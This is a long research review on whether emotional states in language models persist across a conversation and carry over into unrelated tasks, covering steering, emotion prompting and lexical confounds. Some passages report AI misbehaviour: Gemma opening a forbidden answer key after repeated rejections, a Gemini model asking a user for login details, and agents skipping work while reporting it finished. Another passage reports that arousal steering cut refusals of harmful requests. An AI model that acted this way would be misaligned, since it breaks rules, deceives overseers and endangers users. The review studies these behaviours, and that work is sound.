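The cache can also hold traces of other concepts. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers added a concept to a Qwen model's activations while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it and asked the model whether it had noticed anything. According to Berg and Kaiser, the result shows that some open models can detect and identify such concepts, and that they need the cache to do it. They also cite work by Sauers and colleagues in which brief steering left emotional traces that were still in the activations hundreds of tokens later.

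*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tested unsteered models on a history that the researchers had produced by steering a model with an emotion vector. Pain left almost no trace, but other states left traces that grew with the strength of the steering. Berg and Kaiser combined contentment, relief, dread and several other states into a single vector, so their results don't show which of these states last.

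Training seems to determine whether a trace affects behavior. The effect on choices was nearly absent in the pretrained version of OLMo-2-32B and emerged mainly during direct preference optimization, a stage of post-training that teaches a model to favor the better of two replies. The direction for positive and negative emotion was almost the same before and after. So even here, explaining the behavior requires both a temporary trace and a lasting tendency to act on it.

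All the emotional traces in these experiments came from steering, in which researchers add a vector to the model's activations. No one does this in an ordinary conversation when the model reads about its failed tests. The experiments show that a cache can hold an emotional trace, but they don't show whether five failed tests would leave a similar one.

### Conversations that settle into a pattern

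Models can develop, without any steering, something that looks like a mood over many turns. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models impossible number puzzles and rejected every answer. Another model scored the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. Gemma 3 27B's average rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and more than 70% of its eight-turn conversations contained strong negative emotion. For models outside the Gemma and Gemini families, the figure was below 1%.

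The rise shows that the effects of rejections add up, as the effects of bad events do in an animal's mood. But the rejections continued until the end, so the rise doesn't show that the frustration would have lasted after they stopped.

A second experiment came closer to testing this. Soligo and colleagues took extremely distressed replies, cut them off 200 tokens before the end, had Claude reword them, and asked several models to continue. No model consistently recovered. Even a version of Gemma that they had successfully trained to stay calm remained strongly frustrated in 38% of its continuations. But the models were continuing reworded text and had no cache from the original conversation, so the distressed words alone were enough to sustain the distress.

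Some researchers also apply the idea of attractors to whole conversations. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that copies of Claude Opus 4 reached a "spiritual bliss" state in more than 90% of their conversations with each other. The copies first discussed philosophy, then expressed gratitude to each other, and finally exchanged symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerated the other's positive tendencies, so small biases grew from turn to turn. This explanation requires only that each copy respond to the latest text.

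Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into 384 numbers representing its meaning and subtracted the average for the topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies tended to fall in a region characteristic of that model. The pattern persisted when they replaced the roles of supporter and opponent with neutral ones, and when they repeated some of the debates.

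The regions may overlap more than the paper's main score suggests. To get this score, Ko and Geiping divided the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the average squared distance of one model's endpoints from their own center. They treat values above 1 as a sign of separation. But the first quantity equals

W(A) + W(B) + (distance between the two centers)²

where W(A) and W(B) are the spreads of the two models' endpoints. Dividing by W(A) can never give less than 1, and two identical groups of endpoints would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The repeated debates are therefore better evidence than the score.

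Different models also influenced each other. On a scale from 0 (the model ended up where it does with a copy of itself) to 1 (it ended up where its partner usually does), GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku averaged 0.27. Claude's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Claude often does.

If these attractors are real, they are better evidence of traits than of emotional states. An emotional state that depends on events should make conversations end differently depending on what happened in them, but a model's conversations tended to end similarly whatever the subject. The mouse neurons described earlier, by contrast, kept a rough record of how much stimulation they had received. The debate experiments also measured the wording and style of replies, not emotion in the activations.

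### States that designers add

A model starts each conversation afresh. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that commercial chat programs create continuity by resending earlier text or using a separate memory. It also cites evidence that leading models failed to keep a hidden state from one turn to the next even when instructed to. A designer who wants an agent to have lasting moods therefore has to build them in.

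In *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, the agent's emotional variable, a, has three components: how positive, how intense and how dominant the emotion is. After each turn t, a program estimates the emotion of the latest exchange, âₜ, using a list of positive and negative words. It then updates the variable:

uₜ₊₁ = μuₜ + (1 − μ)(âₜ − aₜ)

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + uₜ₊₁

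Here u is how fast the emotion is changing, and μ, between 0 and 1, is its inertia. The program describes the current emotion to the model in the next prompt. In the stateless control, aₜ = âₜ.

Suppose that μ is 0.8, the agent starts at zero, and one insult produces an estimate of −1, followed by neutral turns with estimates of 0. The emotion falls to −0.20, then to −0.32 and −0.35, before starting to recover at −0.31. Because of inertia, it keeps falling for two turns after the insult, which wouldn't happen if it were a simple reaction to the latest message.

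The researcher tested the agent in a 25-turn dialogue that turned hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. With μ at 0.8, the emotion became positive again at about turn 14 in all five runs. With μ at 0.95, it never did, so a lasting mood can make an agent worse at responding to changed circumstances. The control did not recover either, but this means little because its emotion had stayed near zero throughout.

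A version with no inertia (μ = 0) also fell and recovered in all five runs. Its equations reduce to aₜ₊₁ = âₜ, so the variable repeats the estimate from the previous turn. Any longer persistence probably came from the loop between the variable and the text. A negative value in the prompt would have led to gloomier replies and then to another negative estimate.

Other designers set their own decay rates. The agents in *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) blend old and new emotions in a 70/30 ratio. In one test, an agent's joy at reaching a goal fell in steps from 0.67 to 0.22 and then returned to neutral. Results like this show that the program works as intended, but they are not discoveries about language models.

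In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) saved emotion as activations instead. While Gemma 3 1B read about an experience, a program stored the emotional features that distinguished that experience from others. When the model later met a similar situation, the program added these features back to the model's activations as an "echo". Glover compared the echo with a written description of the experience on two tasks.

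In one task, the model read about bad experiences in an abandoned warehouse district and good ones in a sunny market, then wrote stories set in new places. Another model rated how threatening each story was. The slope in the table below measures how steeply the threat ratings rose as the new place became more like the warehouse district. In the other task, the model chose between a path where earlier travelers had been harmed and a safe one. It strongly tended to pick the harmful path because it favored the color blue.

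| What the model received | Threat slope | Safe path chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.56 | 20% |
| Echo only | 0.80 | 22% |
| Description only | 1.20 | 52% |
| Both | 1.13 | 80% |

The echo changed the tone of the stories on its own, but it affected the choice of path only when the model also had the facts. Glover compares this to patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, who can understand a risk and still fail to avoid it.

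The result for choices comes from 40 answers per condition from a very small model. The echo also had to be four times as strong as in the stories, and at that strength about half of the responses went off topic. As in the blackmail experiments, the program added the emotion at every token while the model wrote.

An emotional variable would enter every prompt the coding agent receives, including those about the spreadsheets, so any mood left over from debugging could influence that work. Glover's program adds an echo only when the new situation resembles the old one, so it might make the agent more cautious with a similar bug but would probably not affect the spreadsheet work.

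## Does emotion induced by text carry over into unrelated tasks?

An ordinary conversation consists only of text, with no steering or stored emotional variable. Researchers can still try to induce an emotion by having a model read or write something emotional. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) calls this method emotion prompting to distinguish it from steering. If the model then does an unrelated task differently, some effect of the text has carried over.

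Emotional texts greatly change how models describe themselves but have much smaller effects on what models do, and these smaller effects often differ between models.

### Anxious writing, slot machines and stereotypes

In an early experiment, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write roughly 100 words about something that made it feel sad and anxious, or happy and relaxed (*Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*, 2023). As a control, they asked it to write about a fact it knew. They collected three texts of each kind and put one at the start of every later prompt.

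The researchers first gave GPT-3.5 an anxiety questionnaire with 21 items, such as "I feel agonized over my problems", and scored each answer from 1 to 4. The average score was 2.03 after a neutral text, 2.53 after an anxious one and 1.77 after a happy one. The items are meant to measure trait anxiety, which should be stable, but a 100-word text changed GPT-3.5's scores.

The next task was a game with two slot machines that differed in their average payout. GPT-3.5 played 200 games of ten rounds with each of the nine texts. A good player has to balance exploiting the machine that looks better against exploring the other one. To separate these strategies, the researchers fitted the formula

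P(machine 1) = Φ(w₁V + w₂V/TU + w₃RU)

Here V is how much better machine 1 has looked so far, TU is the total uncertainty about both machines, and RU is how much more uncertain machine 1 is than machine 2. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. A large w₁ means the player exploits what it has learned. A large w₂ means it chooses more randomly when it knows little, and a large w₃ means it deliberately tries the less familiar machine.

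GPT-3.5 explored more, exploited less and won less after anxious texts than after happy ones. But the researchers compared its strategies only between these two conditions, and they report no significant difference in winnings between anxious and neutral texts, so the happy texts may have caused these differences.

The last task tested for stereotypes with questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. In one question, a grandson and a grandfather try to book an Uber, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable using the phone. Answering "the grandfather" counts as biased. Compared with neutral texts, anxious texts multiplied the odds of a biased answer by about 1.4 and happy texts by about 1.1. If the rate after neutral texts were 50%, anxious texts would raise it to about 59%. The effect remained when the researchers counted only questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly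 once it had the missing information, so the model wasn't just getting worse at answering questions.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also varied the strength of the emotion across 30 new texts. Stronger anxiety prompts raised the questionnaire scores (r = 0.78), but the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in bias (r = 0.31). They report this second correlation as significant, but with one data point per text, it would have to exceed about 0.36 to be significant at the 5% level.

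The neutral texts are also a questionable control. As the researchers acknowledge, asking a model for a fact it knows may prepare it for tasks that depend on knowledge. For example, it might make the model more likely to notice that a question can't be answered.

In a 2024 revision, Coda-Forno and colleagues tested 12 models and kept the six that answered the questionnaire consistently. Anxious texts raised the anxiety scores of all six, but they increased bias by about as much as neutral texts did, so the link between anxiety scores and bias was small. This weakens the original finding about bias. The revision also left out the slot machines, so the finding about exploration rests on one model that is now several years old.

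### Why a higher anxiety score is not carryover

Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, found a much larger change in GPT-4's questionnaire scores. They used the state items of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, which give a total between 20 and 80. The model answered the items first with no other text, then after each of five first-person trauma stories of about 300 words, and finally after a trauma story followed by one of five relaxation exercises.

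| What GPT-4 read before each item | Average score | Range across texts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.8 | – |
| A trauma story | 67.8 | 61.6 (car accident) to 77.2 (military) |
| A trauma story, then a relaxation exercise | 44.4 | 35.6 (exercise written by ChatGPT) to 54 (winter scene) |

In people, a score of 45 or more counts as high anxiety. A neutral text about two-chamber legislatures raised the score less than any trauma story did, and a passage from a vacuum cleaner manual lowered it less than any exercise did. The emotional content of the texts therefore mattered, not just their length.

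Even so, the result doesn't show carryover, because the questionnaire is about what the story describes. A model given a first-person account of an ambush can answer "I am tense" based on the account alone. It would be carryover if the ambush story changed how GPT-4 did an unrelated task, such as translating a contract.

The result doesn't show persistence either. The researchers sent each item in a separate prompt and repeated the whole story before it, so no emotional state had to last from one item to the next. They added the relaxation exercises after the story and left the story in place. The score may have stayed above its starting level simply because the description of trauma was still in GPT-4's prompt.

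Ben-Zion and colleagues say they use "state anxiety" as a metaphor for the model's answers. They cite the earlier work on bias as a reason to reduce these scores and suggest that relaxation texts might reduce bias too, but they didn't measure bias or performance on any other task. The University of Zurich listed the effect on performance as an open question when it announced the study. In the Tolkien experiments, role-played characters' ratings of their own values predicted their choices poorly, so an anxiety score may not predict behavior any better.

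### One hundred rounds of gambling

The Iowa Gambling Task is a better test because a player has to learn from experience over many rounds. Psychologists introduced it in 1994 to study people with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex. The player starts with a loan of $2,000 and draws 100 times from four decks of cards:

| Deck | Gain per draw | Penalties | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Frequent, smaller | Loss |
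| B | $100 | Rare, larger | Loss |
| C | $50 | Frequent, smaller | Profit |
| D | $50 | Rare, larger | Profit |

In a 2008 study by De Vries and colleagues, a happy mood led people to improve sharply early on in this task, while sad players improved more gradually. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, looked for similar effects in language models.

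The researchers asked a model to imagine a scene that would cause a strong emotion and describe it in about 100 words without naming the emotion. In one scene meant to cause anger, a friend loses a job to someone less deserving and the employer makes a sarcastic remark. They inserted the scene as the model's own answer to the question "How are you feeling right now?" and then explained the game. The scene stayed in the context for all 100 rounds.

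Three people who read 80 of the scenes identified the intended emotion 95% of the time. The researchers also had six small models rate how pleasant and how intense the emotion in the scenes was. They kept the four models whose ratings distinguished anger from sadness, and focused on anger because its ratings were consistent and far from neutral. But the researchers told the models to rate the emotion in the text, not their own, so these checks establish that the scenes conveyed anger but not that the models were in an angry state.

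Each of the four models played the game as three kinds of agent:

- The Query agent received a list of all its past choices and their results before each draw.
- The ReAct agent wrote a short piece of reasoning before each choice, and this reasoning stayed in its context.
- The Reflexion agent kept a short note on strategy and revised it using the latest three rounds. Its learning was the most like that of people.

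Ho and colleagues ran every configuration with 18 random seeds. Each seed fixed the chance events in a game, so the angry and neutral players faced the same schedule of gains and penalties. The score for any stretch of the game was the number of draws from the good decks minus the number from the bad ones.

The main result was null. Ho and colleagues compared anger with the neutral condition for all 12 combinations of model and agent, using four measures that focused on the first 40 rounds. Only two of the 48 comparisons, both for Qwen3-4B as a ReAct agent, were significant at the 5% level, which is about as many as chance would produce.

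A null result means little if the experiment was too small to find an effect. Switching one draw from a bad deck to a good one changes the score by two points. In a block of 20 rounds, the smallest difference the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.2 to 4.6 points for the Query and ReAct agents, or roughly one or two draws. For the Reflexion agents it was 6.1 to 8.0 points, so anger could have changed two or three of their draws per block without the researchers noticing.

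The individual results are also consistent with a small harmful effect. Anger lowered profits in 10 of the 12 combinations, including all nine that used a Llama or Qwen model. On average across all 12, it lowered the 40-round score by about two points, or the equivalent of one worse draw in 40. The combinations shared the same seeds, so they are not 12 independent tests, but the pattern is worth checking with more runs.

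Some of the agents also barely learned the game, so anger had little or no learning to disrupt. Even without anger, the Query agents based on Llama and the two Qwen models made slightly worse choices in rounds 21 to 40 than in rounds 1 to 20. Qwen2.5-7B as a ReAct agent scored zero in both blocks of rounds in every neutral run.

### Anger after a bad start

Ho and colleagues found no general pattern, so they looked for narrower effects of anger. They plotted the Reflexion agents' scores in rounds 21 to 40 against their scores in rounds 1 to 20. Among the agents that started badly, neutral ones tended to switch to the good decks, while angry ones were more likely to stay with the bad decks. This difference was significant only in GPT-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. It was weak in Qwen3-4B, and Llama-3.1-8B showed little sensitivity to anger.

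To find out why, the researchers fitted a formula to the choices of the GPT-oss-20b agent:

P(deck d) ∝ exp(βμ_d + γσ_d)

Here μ_d is the average result from deck d so far, and σ_d = 1/√(n_d + 1) measures uncertainty, where n_d is the number of earlier draws from that deck. The uncertainty is 1 for an untried deck and 0.5 for a deck drawn three times. A higher β means the agent relies more on what it has learned, and a higher γ means it is more attracted to unfamiliar decks.

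Angry agents had a lower β in rounds 21 to 30, which fits the idea that they responded less to losses. But they also had a higher γ between rounds 20 and 40, meaning they were more drawn to unfamiliar decks. That should make them more likely to leave a bad deck, so the two results are hard to reconcile. Because the researchers looked for this effect in four models after the main comparison had failed, the chance of at least one false positive was about 19%. The effect needs a replication that tests for it from the start.

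Anger also affected how much some agents explored, which Ho and colleagues measured by counting how many different decks an agent tried in its first ten rounds. Among Query agents, anger reduced exploration by 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of how much runs normally vary) in Qwen3-4B and 0.87 in Qwen2.5-7B, but increased it by 0.33 in GPT-oss-20b and 0.56 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers found a similar reversal in how soon an agent committed to a deck, which they defined as the start of its first run of three identical choices. Anger made the Qwen2.5-7B Query agent commit about 11 rounds earlier, but it made the GPT-oss-20b Query agent commit later, by 0.85 standard deviations. The Qwen result (p = 0.0003) would remain significant after correcting for all 12 combinations tested, which makes it the strongest evidence of carryover in the study.

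These changes in exploration did not reliably lead to better or worse choices in rounds 21 to 40. A developer who knew only that an agent had written an angry scene could not predict whether it would settle on a strategy sooner or later, or whether it would do worse.

### An emotional remark before a standard question

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, tested whether expressing emotion in a prompt affects the accuracy of a model's answers. They added a sentence of five to eight words before each question, expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise, and compared the results with those for the same questions alone. The questions came from six standard tests covering arithmetic, medicine, reading, common sense, social situations and a mixture of hard reasoning problems.

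In Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, most changes in accuracy were close to zero. The full results for arithmetic also include a GPT-OSS model:

| Model | Accuracy with no emotional sentence | Range with an emotional sentence first | Lowest accuracy after rewording the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.97% | 94.62% to 95.42% | 88.36% |
| GPT-OSS | 94.67% | 92.87% to 94.90% | 86.96% |
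| Llama 3.3 | 95.00% | 94.62% to 95.12% | 87.18% |
| Qwen3 | 93.93% | 93.74% to 94.15% | 86.66% |

In all four models, anger lowered accuracy and happiness raised it, but apart from a 1.8-point drop in GPT-OSS, the changes were smaller than 0.4 points. Rewording the question lowered accuracy far more than putting an emotional sentence in front of it. Moving the emotional sentence to the middle or end of the question made little difference.

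The researchers also checked whether their sentences were too weak or too artificial. On medical questions, changing "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" had no consistent effect. In a separate check on 219 medical questions, sentences written by people gave much the same results as those from GPT-4o.

The results varied most on the test of social situations, where the same emotion could improve one model's performance and worsen another's. A remark about feelings was also most likely to seem relevant to the questions on this test, so an effect there would be weaker evidence of carryover than an effect on arithmetic.

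Zhao and colleagues then trained a small network to choose which of the six emotions to add to each question. On five tests, its choices scored at least as high as the average for using the same emotion on every question, and often higher. They take this as evidence that emotional wording has a weak but usable effect that depends on the question. But they didn't train a network to choose among six unemotional sentences, which might have worked just as well if different openings happen to help with different questions.

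The sentences also expressed the user's emotion toward the assistant, not an emotion that the model was supposed to adopt. A model can detect that a user is angry and still do the arithmetic as usual. The study is good evidence that such remarks seldom affect accuracy, but it doesn't test how a model behaves after its own failures.

### Fifteen rounds of sad news

A longer exposure might have a larger effect. In *Large Language Models have Chain-of-Affective*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had models from eight families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, read 15 sad news stories in a row. The models answered nine psychological questionnaires after every third story.

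Depression scores rose until about the eighth story, then leveled off, and in several models fell after the eleventh. Scores for aggression, fear, jealousy, and proneness to shame and guilt changed little. The researchers interpret this as a change in the models' state but not their traits. But the anxious texts changed GPT-3.5's answers to items about trait anxiety. Both results fit a simpler description, in which sad news changes answers about sadness and anxious text changes answers about anxiety, whether the items are meant to measure a state or a trait.

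The researchers describe the late fall in depression as "defensive numbing", but their method may also explain it. The models lost track of earlier material during the long exposure, so the researchers rebuilt each model's emotional condition from summaries that combined its self-reports with its questionnaire results. Some of the changes over time may come from these summaries rather than from the news.

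Xu and colleagues next gave the leading model from each family four other tasks, both with no history and after the sad news. Performance on translation, summarization and factual questions typically changed by 0% to 1%. But when the models continued a story, GPT-4o, as the judge, scored several of them higher after the sad news, with gains of up to 86 points for Qwen and about 16 to 18 points for DeepSeek and Kimi.

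The experiment didn't test models that had read 15 neutral news stories, so the improvement might come from reading any news at all or from having a longer input. Sad material also fits naturally into story writing. The judge may have preferred the more detailed and consoling stories that followed, which would be a real change in behavior but would be little evidence of how models would convert spreadsheets.

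In another experiment, models chose what to read from ten headlines in each of ten rounds. They tended to pick negative stories, and their depression scores rose faster than when the researchers chose the negative stories for them. A low mood could lead models to choose gloomy stories, which then lower their mood further, but a model that always prefers bad news would produce the same pattern. To show that mood affects the choice, the researchers would need to offer the same headlines to models in different moods and compare what they choose.

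Xu and colleagues also put models that had read the sad news into group discussions of controversial topics. When seven of the eight participants had read it, the remaining one took on their emotional tone in every discussion, but when only one had read it, its influence on the others was weak. Each setting had only 14 to 17 discussions. Seven gloomy participants also write much more gloomy text than one, which could partly explain the difference.

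### Where the effects appear

| Experiment | Models | What the model did afterward | Was the emotional text still in context? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coda-Forno and colleagues, original version | GPT-3.5 | Slot machines, ambiguous questions | Yes | More exploration than after happy texts; odds of bias 1.4 times those after neutral texts |
| Ben-Zion and colleagues | GPT-4 | Anxiety questionnaire only | Yes, repeated before every item | Score rose from 30.8 to 67.8 |
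| Ho and colleagues | Four open models, up to 20 billion parameters | 100 card draws | Yes | None on average; early effects differed in direction |
| Zhao and colleagues | Mainly three open models | Six standard tests | Yes, in the same prompt | Mostly close to zero |
| Xu and colleagues | Leading models from eight families | Translation, summaries, factual questions, stories | As summaries of the model's emotional condition | 0% to 1%, except in stories |

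Emotional text affects a model's answers most when the questions are about emotion. Its effects are smaller and less consistent when the answer is open to interpretation, as in stories, social situations and questions with missing information. When a question has a single correct answer, emotional text makes almost no difference to accuracy.

The effect of emotional text might also depend on how far back it is in the context, but none of these experiments tested this properly. The clearest effects in the gambling task came in the first ten or twenty rounds. That would fit an emotion that wears off, but an agent also knows least about the decks in early rounds, so anything else in its context can influence its choices more. A better experiment would vary only the amount of neutral work between the text and the task.

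Three groups have found that emotional text changes models' questionnaire answers, although the first two groups share several members. This is the best-replicated positive result, but it doesn't show carryover into unrelated tasks. The null results for accuracy are also consistent, since neither a short remark nor 15 sad stories had much effect on questions with definite answers. No one has independently replicated the increase in bias, the angry agents' failure to recover from a bad start, or the improvement in stories. The slot machine and card experiments don't replicate each other either, because one compared anxiety with happiness and the other compared anger with a neutral condition.

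Small open models can show that an effect is possible, but they are a poor guide to its size or direction in frontier models. Anger had opposite effects on exploration in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are nearly the same size, so scale doesn't explain the difference. The null results are also weak evidence about frontier models. GPT-oss-20b learned the card game best and was the only model in which anger significantly affected recovery from a bad start. If an emotion interferes with learning from losses, the effect may be easier to find in models that learn well.

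Differences between models persist in larger systems. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro on questions from patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm, some anxious about a rupture and others about treatment. Gemini opened with empathy in 85% of its replies to patients who feared a rupture and 40% of its replies to those who feared treatment. Claude showed the opposite pattern, at 28% and 48%. The anxiety was about the decision the patient faced, so this isn't carryover into an unrelated task, but it is a reason not to assume that all frontier models react to emotional text in the same way.

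None of these experiments measured whether a model skips part of a tedious job and reports it as finished. Accuracy on exam questions is a poor substitute, because a model can know how to do a task and still skip parts of it. A test of this would need many more runs than the 18 used for each configuration of the card game. Researchers would need about 115 runs after failures and as many after successes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the 20% and 7.5% cheating rates in the earlier spreadsheet example.

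## Is the carryover caused by a state or by the words still in context?

When emotional text changed how models wrote stories or answered ambiguous questions, that text or a summary of it was still in the context. The words may therefore have changed the behavior directly, without putting the models into any emotional state.

The words still in context could cause the carryover in two ways. Emotional words may make similar words and stories more likely, since sad sentences often follow sad sentences in the documents models learn from. Or the words may prompt the model to play a part, as an actor shouts a line marked "angrily" without being angry.

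Playing a part is close to being in an emotional state, because the Assistant is a character and characters can have moods. But the two explanations differ on what should trigger the behavior. If failure makes the coding agent desperate, five failed tests should affect its work on the spreadsheets even if no one uses an emotional word, and the word "desperate" in an unrelated document should not. If the words are responsible, the reverse should be true.

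### A sad sentence before an unrelated one

*Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (Köprü, Mashal and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 small open models by having them complete short phrases such as "Her passion is". Each phrase came either alone or after an unrelated sentence, such as "I lost my keys on the way here." A separate program estimated how likely each completion was to be positive, neutral or negative. The researchers use the term "expression leakage" for cases where a completion takes on the tone of the added sentence.

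They counted a completion as leaking if it scored higher for the added tone than the completion of the phrase alone did. A rate of 0.5 would mean no leakage. The models' rates on 60 handwritten phrases ranged from 0.65 to 0.77, and negative sentences generally leaked more than positive ones. Telling the post-trained models to ignore irrelevant information made no consistent difference. The rate fell from 0.65 to 0.60 in the largest Llama model but rose from 0.67 to 0.71 in the largest Qwen model.

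Six of the 12 models had not been post-trained as assistants, and their rates were between 0.68 and 0.75. These models had no established Assistant character whose mood the lost keys could have worsened, so an effect on tone doesn't require such a character.

The rates are a poor measure of the effect's size, because even a tiny increase counts as leakage. Köprü and colleagues tested neutral additions, such as "I walked down the hallway", but left them out of the leakage rate, so some of the effect could come from adding any sentence at all. The sentences may also be more related than they seem. After "She received an angry phone call", one model wrote that the painting revealed "a dark secret about her husband's past". This is a sensible continuation, because consecutive sentences usually belong to the same story.

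Models can also carry over grammar from earlier text. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) tested whether models reuse the structure of an unrelated sentence, for example writing "gave the book to the girl" instead of "gave the girl the book". In a hand-checked sample, all three models used the first pattern more often after an unrelated sentence of that form than after no sentence. The difference was weaker and not statistically significant when the comparison was an unrelated sentence of a different form. An emotion experiment that compares a sad text with no text could exaggerate the effect of the sadness in the same way.

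### Stories that never name the emotion

Researchers often try to rule out the influence of emotional words by forbidding the writer to name the emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) shows that this is not enough. Barenholtz took stories that another group had generated with the instructions used for Claude's emotion vectors, and averaged fixed vectors for the words in each story. This method ignores word order and context, and it doesn't involve running a language model on the stories. It still identified the right emotion out of 12 in 41% to 51% of stories, compared with about 8% for random guessing.

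Stories about grief share much of their vocabulary, even if the word "grief" never appears. The angry scenes in the gambling experiment didn't name anger either, but their vocabulary could still have affected how soon an agent settled on a deck of cards.

Barenholtz's objection applies to studies that read emotions from activations, but it doesn't explain the effects of steering. It also doesn't cover tests that change a single number, such as the dose of Tylenol in an otherwise identical message, because average word vectors can't be used to test these cases.

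### An instruction containing the word "upset"

A large experiment in 2026 fits the idea that models act out a role. The experimenter had 18 models, mostly from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, act as a data scientist at a lumber company. Each model had to finish a sales report by 5 p.m. or receive an unsatisfactory performance rating. Only the user had the figures, and the user spent the day stalling the model with scripted messages.

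In the basic version, the models stayed friendly or neutral. In another version, the system prompt gave the user's name as Mike and added, "If you are upset at the user, call them Michael." The user followed the same script, but the models sounded much more frustrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro told the user that it was "incredibly upset". Gemini 3.5 Flash asked the user to share passwords or other login details in about 6.6% of its conversations, while the rate for every other model was close to zero.

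A day of obstruction was therefore not enough to make the models sound upset. But besides adding the word "upset", the instruction suggested that the assistant might become upset and gave it a way to show it. The experimenter did not test a prompt that used "upset" in an unrelated sense, or a user who cooperated from the start, so the results don't isolate the word's effect.

The situation also mattered, at least for some models. Claude models usually began to say "Michael" only late in the day, as the user ruled out helping. Once the user agreed to provide the figures, nearly every model changed its tone, even though the instruction and the whole dispute were still in the context. This is hard to reconcile with either a lasting mood or the idea that angry words simply lead to more angry words.

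### Frustration after plain rejections

Repeated rejection frustrated Gemma 3 27B in the number-puzzle experiment, but a user can reject answers without using emotional words. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) gave the model ordinary requests and responded to its answers four times with "Still wrong. Think harder." A matched control had the same tasks and number of turns, but nothing meant to frustrate the model. Another model rated the frustration in Gemma's replies at 4.6 out of 10 after the rejections and 0.3 in the control. On a neutral turn afterward, the frustration fell to near zero.

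The researchers also gave the model opportunities to break rules. It broke them in 65% of cases after seven rejections and 49% after seven neutral replies. Almost all of the increase came from opening a forbidden answer key. Probes for frustration and desperation, read just before each opportunity, helped predict rule-breaking. When a reading was one standard deviation higher, the odds of rule-breaking were about 1.3 times as high, equivalent to a 65% chance rising to about 71%. The rating of frustration in the written reply did not help predict rule-breaking.

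This suggests that the activations contained useful information that the tone of the text did not, although this was a secondary analysis that the researchers adjusted along the way. The result doesn't show that frustration caused the rule-breaking. Seven rejections are also evidence that the model's own methods aren't working, which is a practical reason to look up the answer. Adding a "desperation" vector lowered rule-breaking by four percentage points, about as much as adding a random vector, but the steering was weak.

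Nor did the effect reach a different kind of task. After the rejections, Gemma was no worse at correcting errors in arithmetic.

### How emotion steering can work through words

Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, but it may still change behavior by making certain words more likely. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this lexical mediation. They found directions for valence and arousal in Llama 3.1-8B and added them while the model responded to harmful requests. Steering toward higher arousal reduced the refusal rate from 86.5% to 59.5%.

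Sun and colleagues noticed that refusals tend to begin with the same few words. "I can't" appeared in 77% of them and in none of the replies that complied, which more often began with "Here" or "Yes". These words also have different emotional associations inside the model.

A simplified calculation shows why that matters. A model gives each possible next token i a score uᵢ · h, where h is the final activations and uᵢ is a fixed vector for that token. For a refusal word r and a compliance word c,

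log(pᵣ / p_c) = (uᵣ − u_c) · h

Adding αv to h changes the logit of "can't" minus the logit of "Here" by α(uᵣ − u_c) · v. If "can't" is less aligned with the high-arousal direction than "Here" is, raising arousal makes "can't" less likely relative to "Here", even if the model's assessment of the request stays the same. The rest of the reply then tends to follow from its first words.

To test whether the words matter, Sun and colleagues picked 21 typical refusal and compliance words. They recorded the words' scores at the start of a reply and kept them fixed for the rest of it:

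| Steering | Refusals normally | Refusals with the 21 scores fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 26.0% |
| Toward lower arousal | 90.0% | 44.0% |

Fixing the scores of 21 random words made no difference, so refusing depends on the model's ability to adjust the scores of these particular words as it writes. Sun and colleagues conclude that steering works through these words too, but the table is weaker evidence for that. Steering raised refusals by 3.5 points normally and by 18 points with the scores of these words fixed. The fixed scores may have included steering's effect on the first word, so the larger increase doesn't show that steering works by a separate route either. Sun and colleagues say other mechanisms may also contribute.

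Even if lexical mediation is correct, a state could still be involved, because any cause of a refusal, including an emotional one, has to make the words of a refusal more likely. Choices between words with no emotional associations are therefore a better test. Berg and Kaiser used meaningless zone names, and the preference reversed when they asked which zone to avoid. A simple tendency to produce pleasant words would not explain that reversal.

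### Steering during unrelated tasks

Steering can change a model's performance on prompts that contain only a task, so emotional words in the prompt aren't necessary for an effect. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* tested this with Qwen3-8B by changing features for valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). Slightly raising arousal improved success on logic, coding and mathematics by 4.7% compared with neutral. The success rate of an agent built on the same model rose by 16% at the best setting for valence, 17% for arousal and 28% for dominance.

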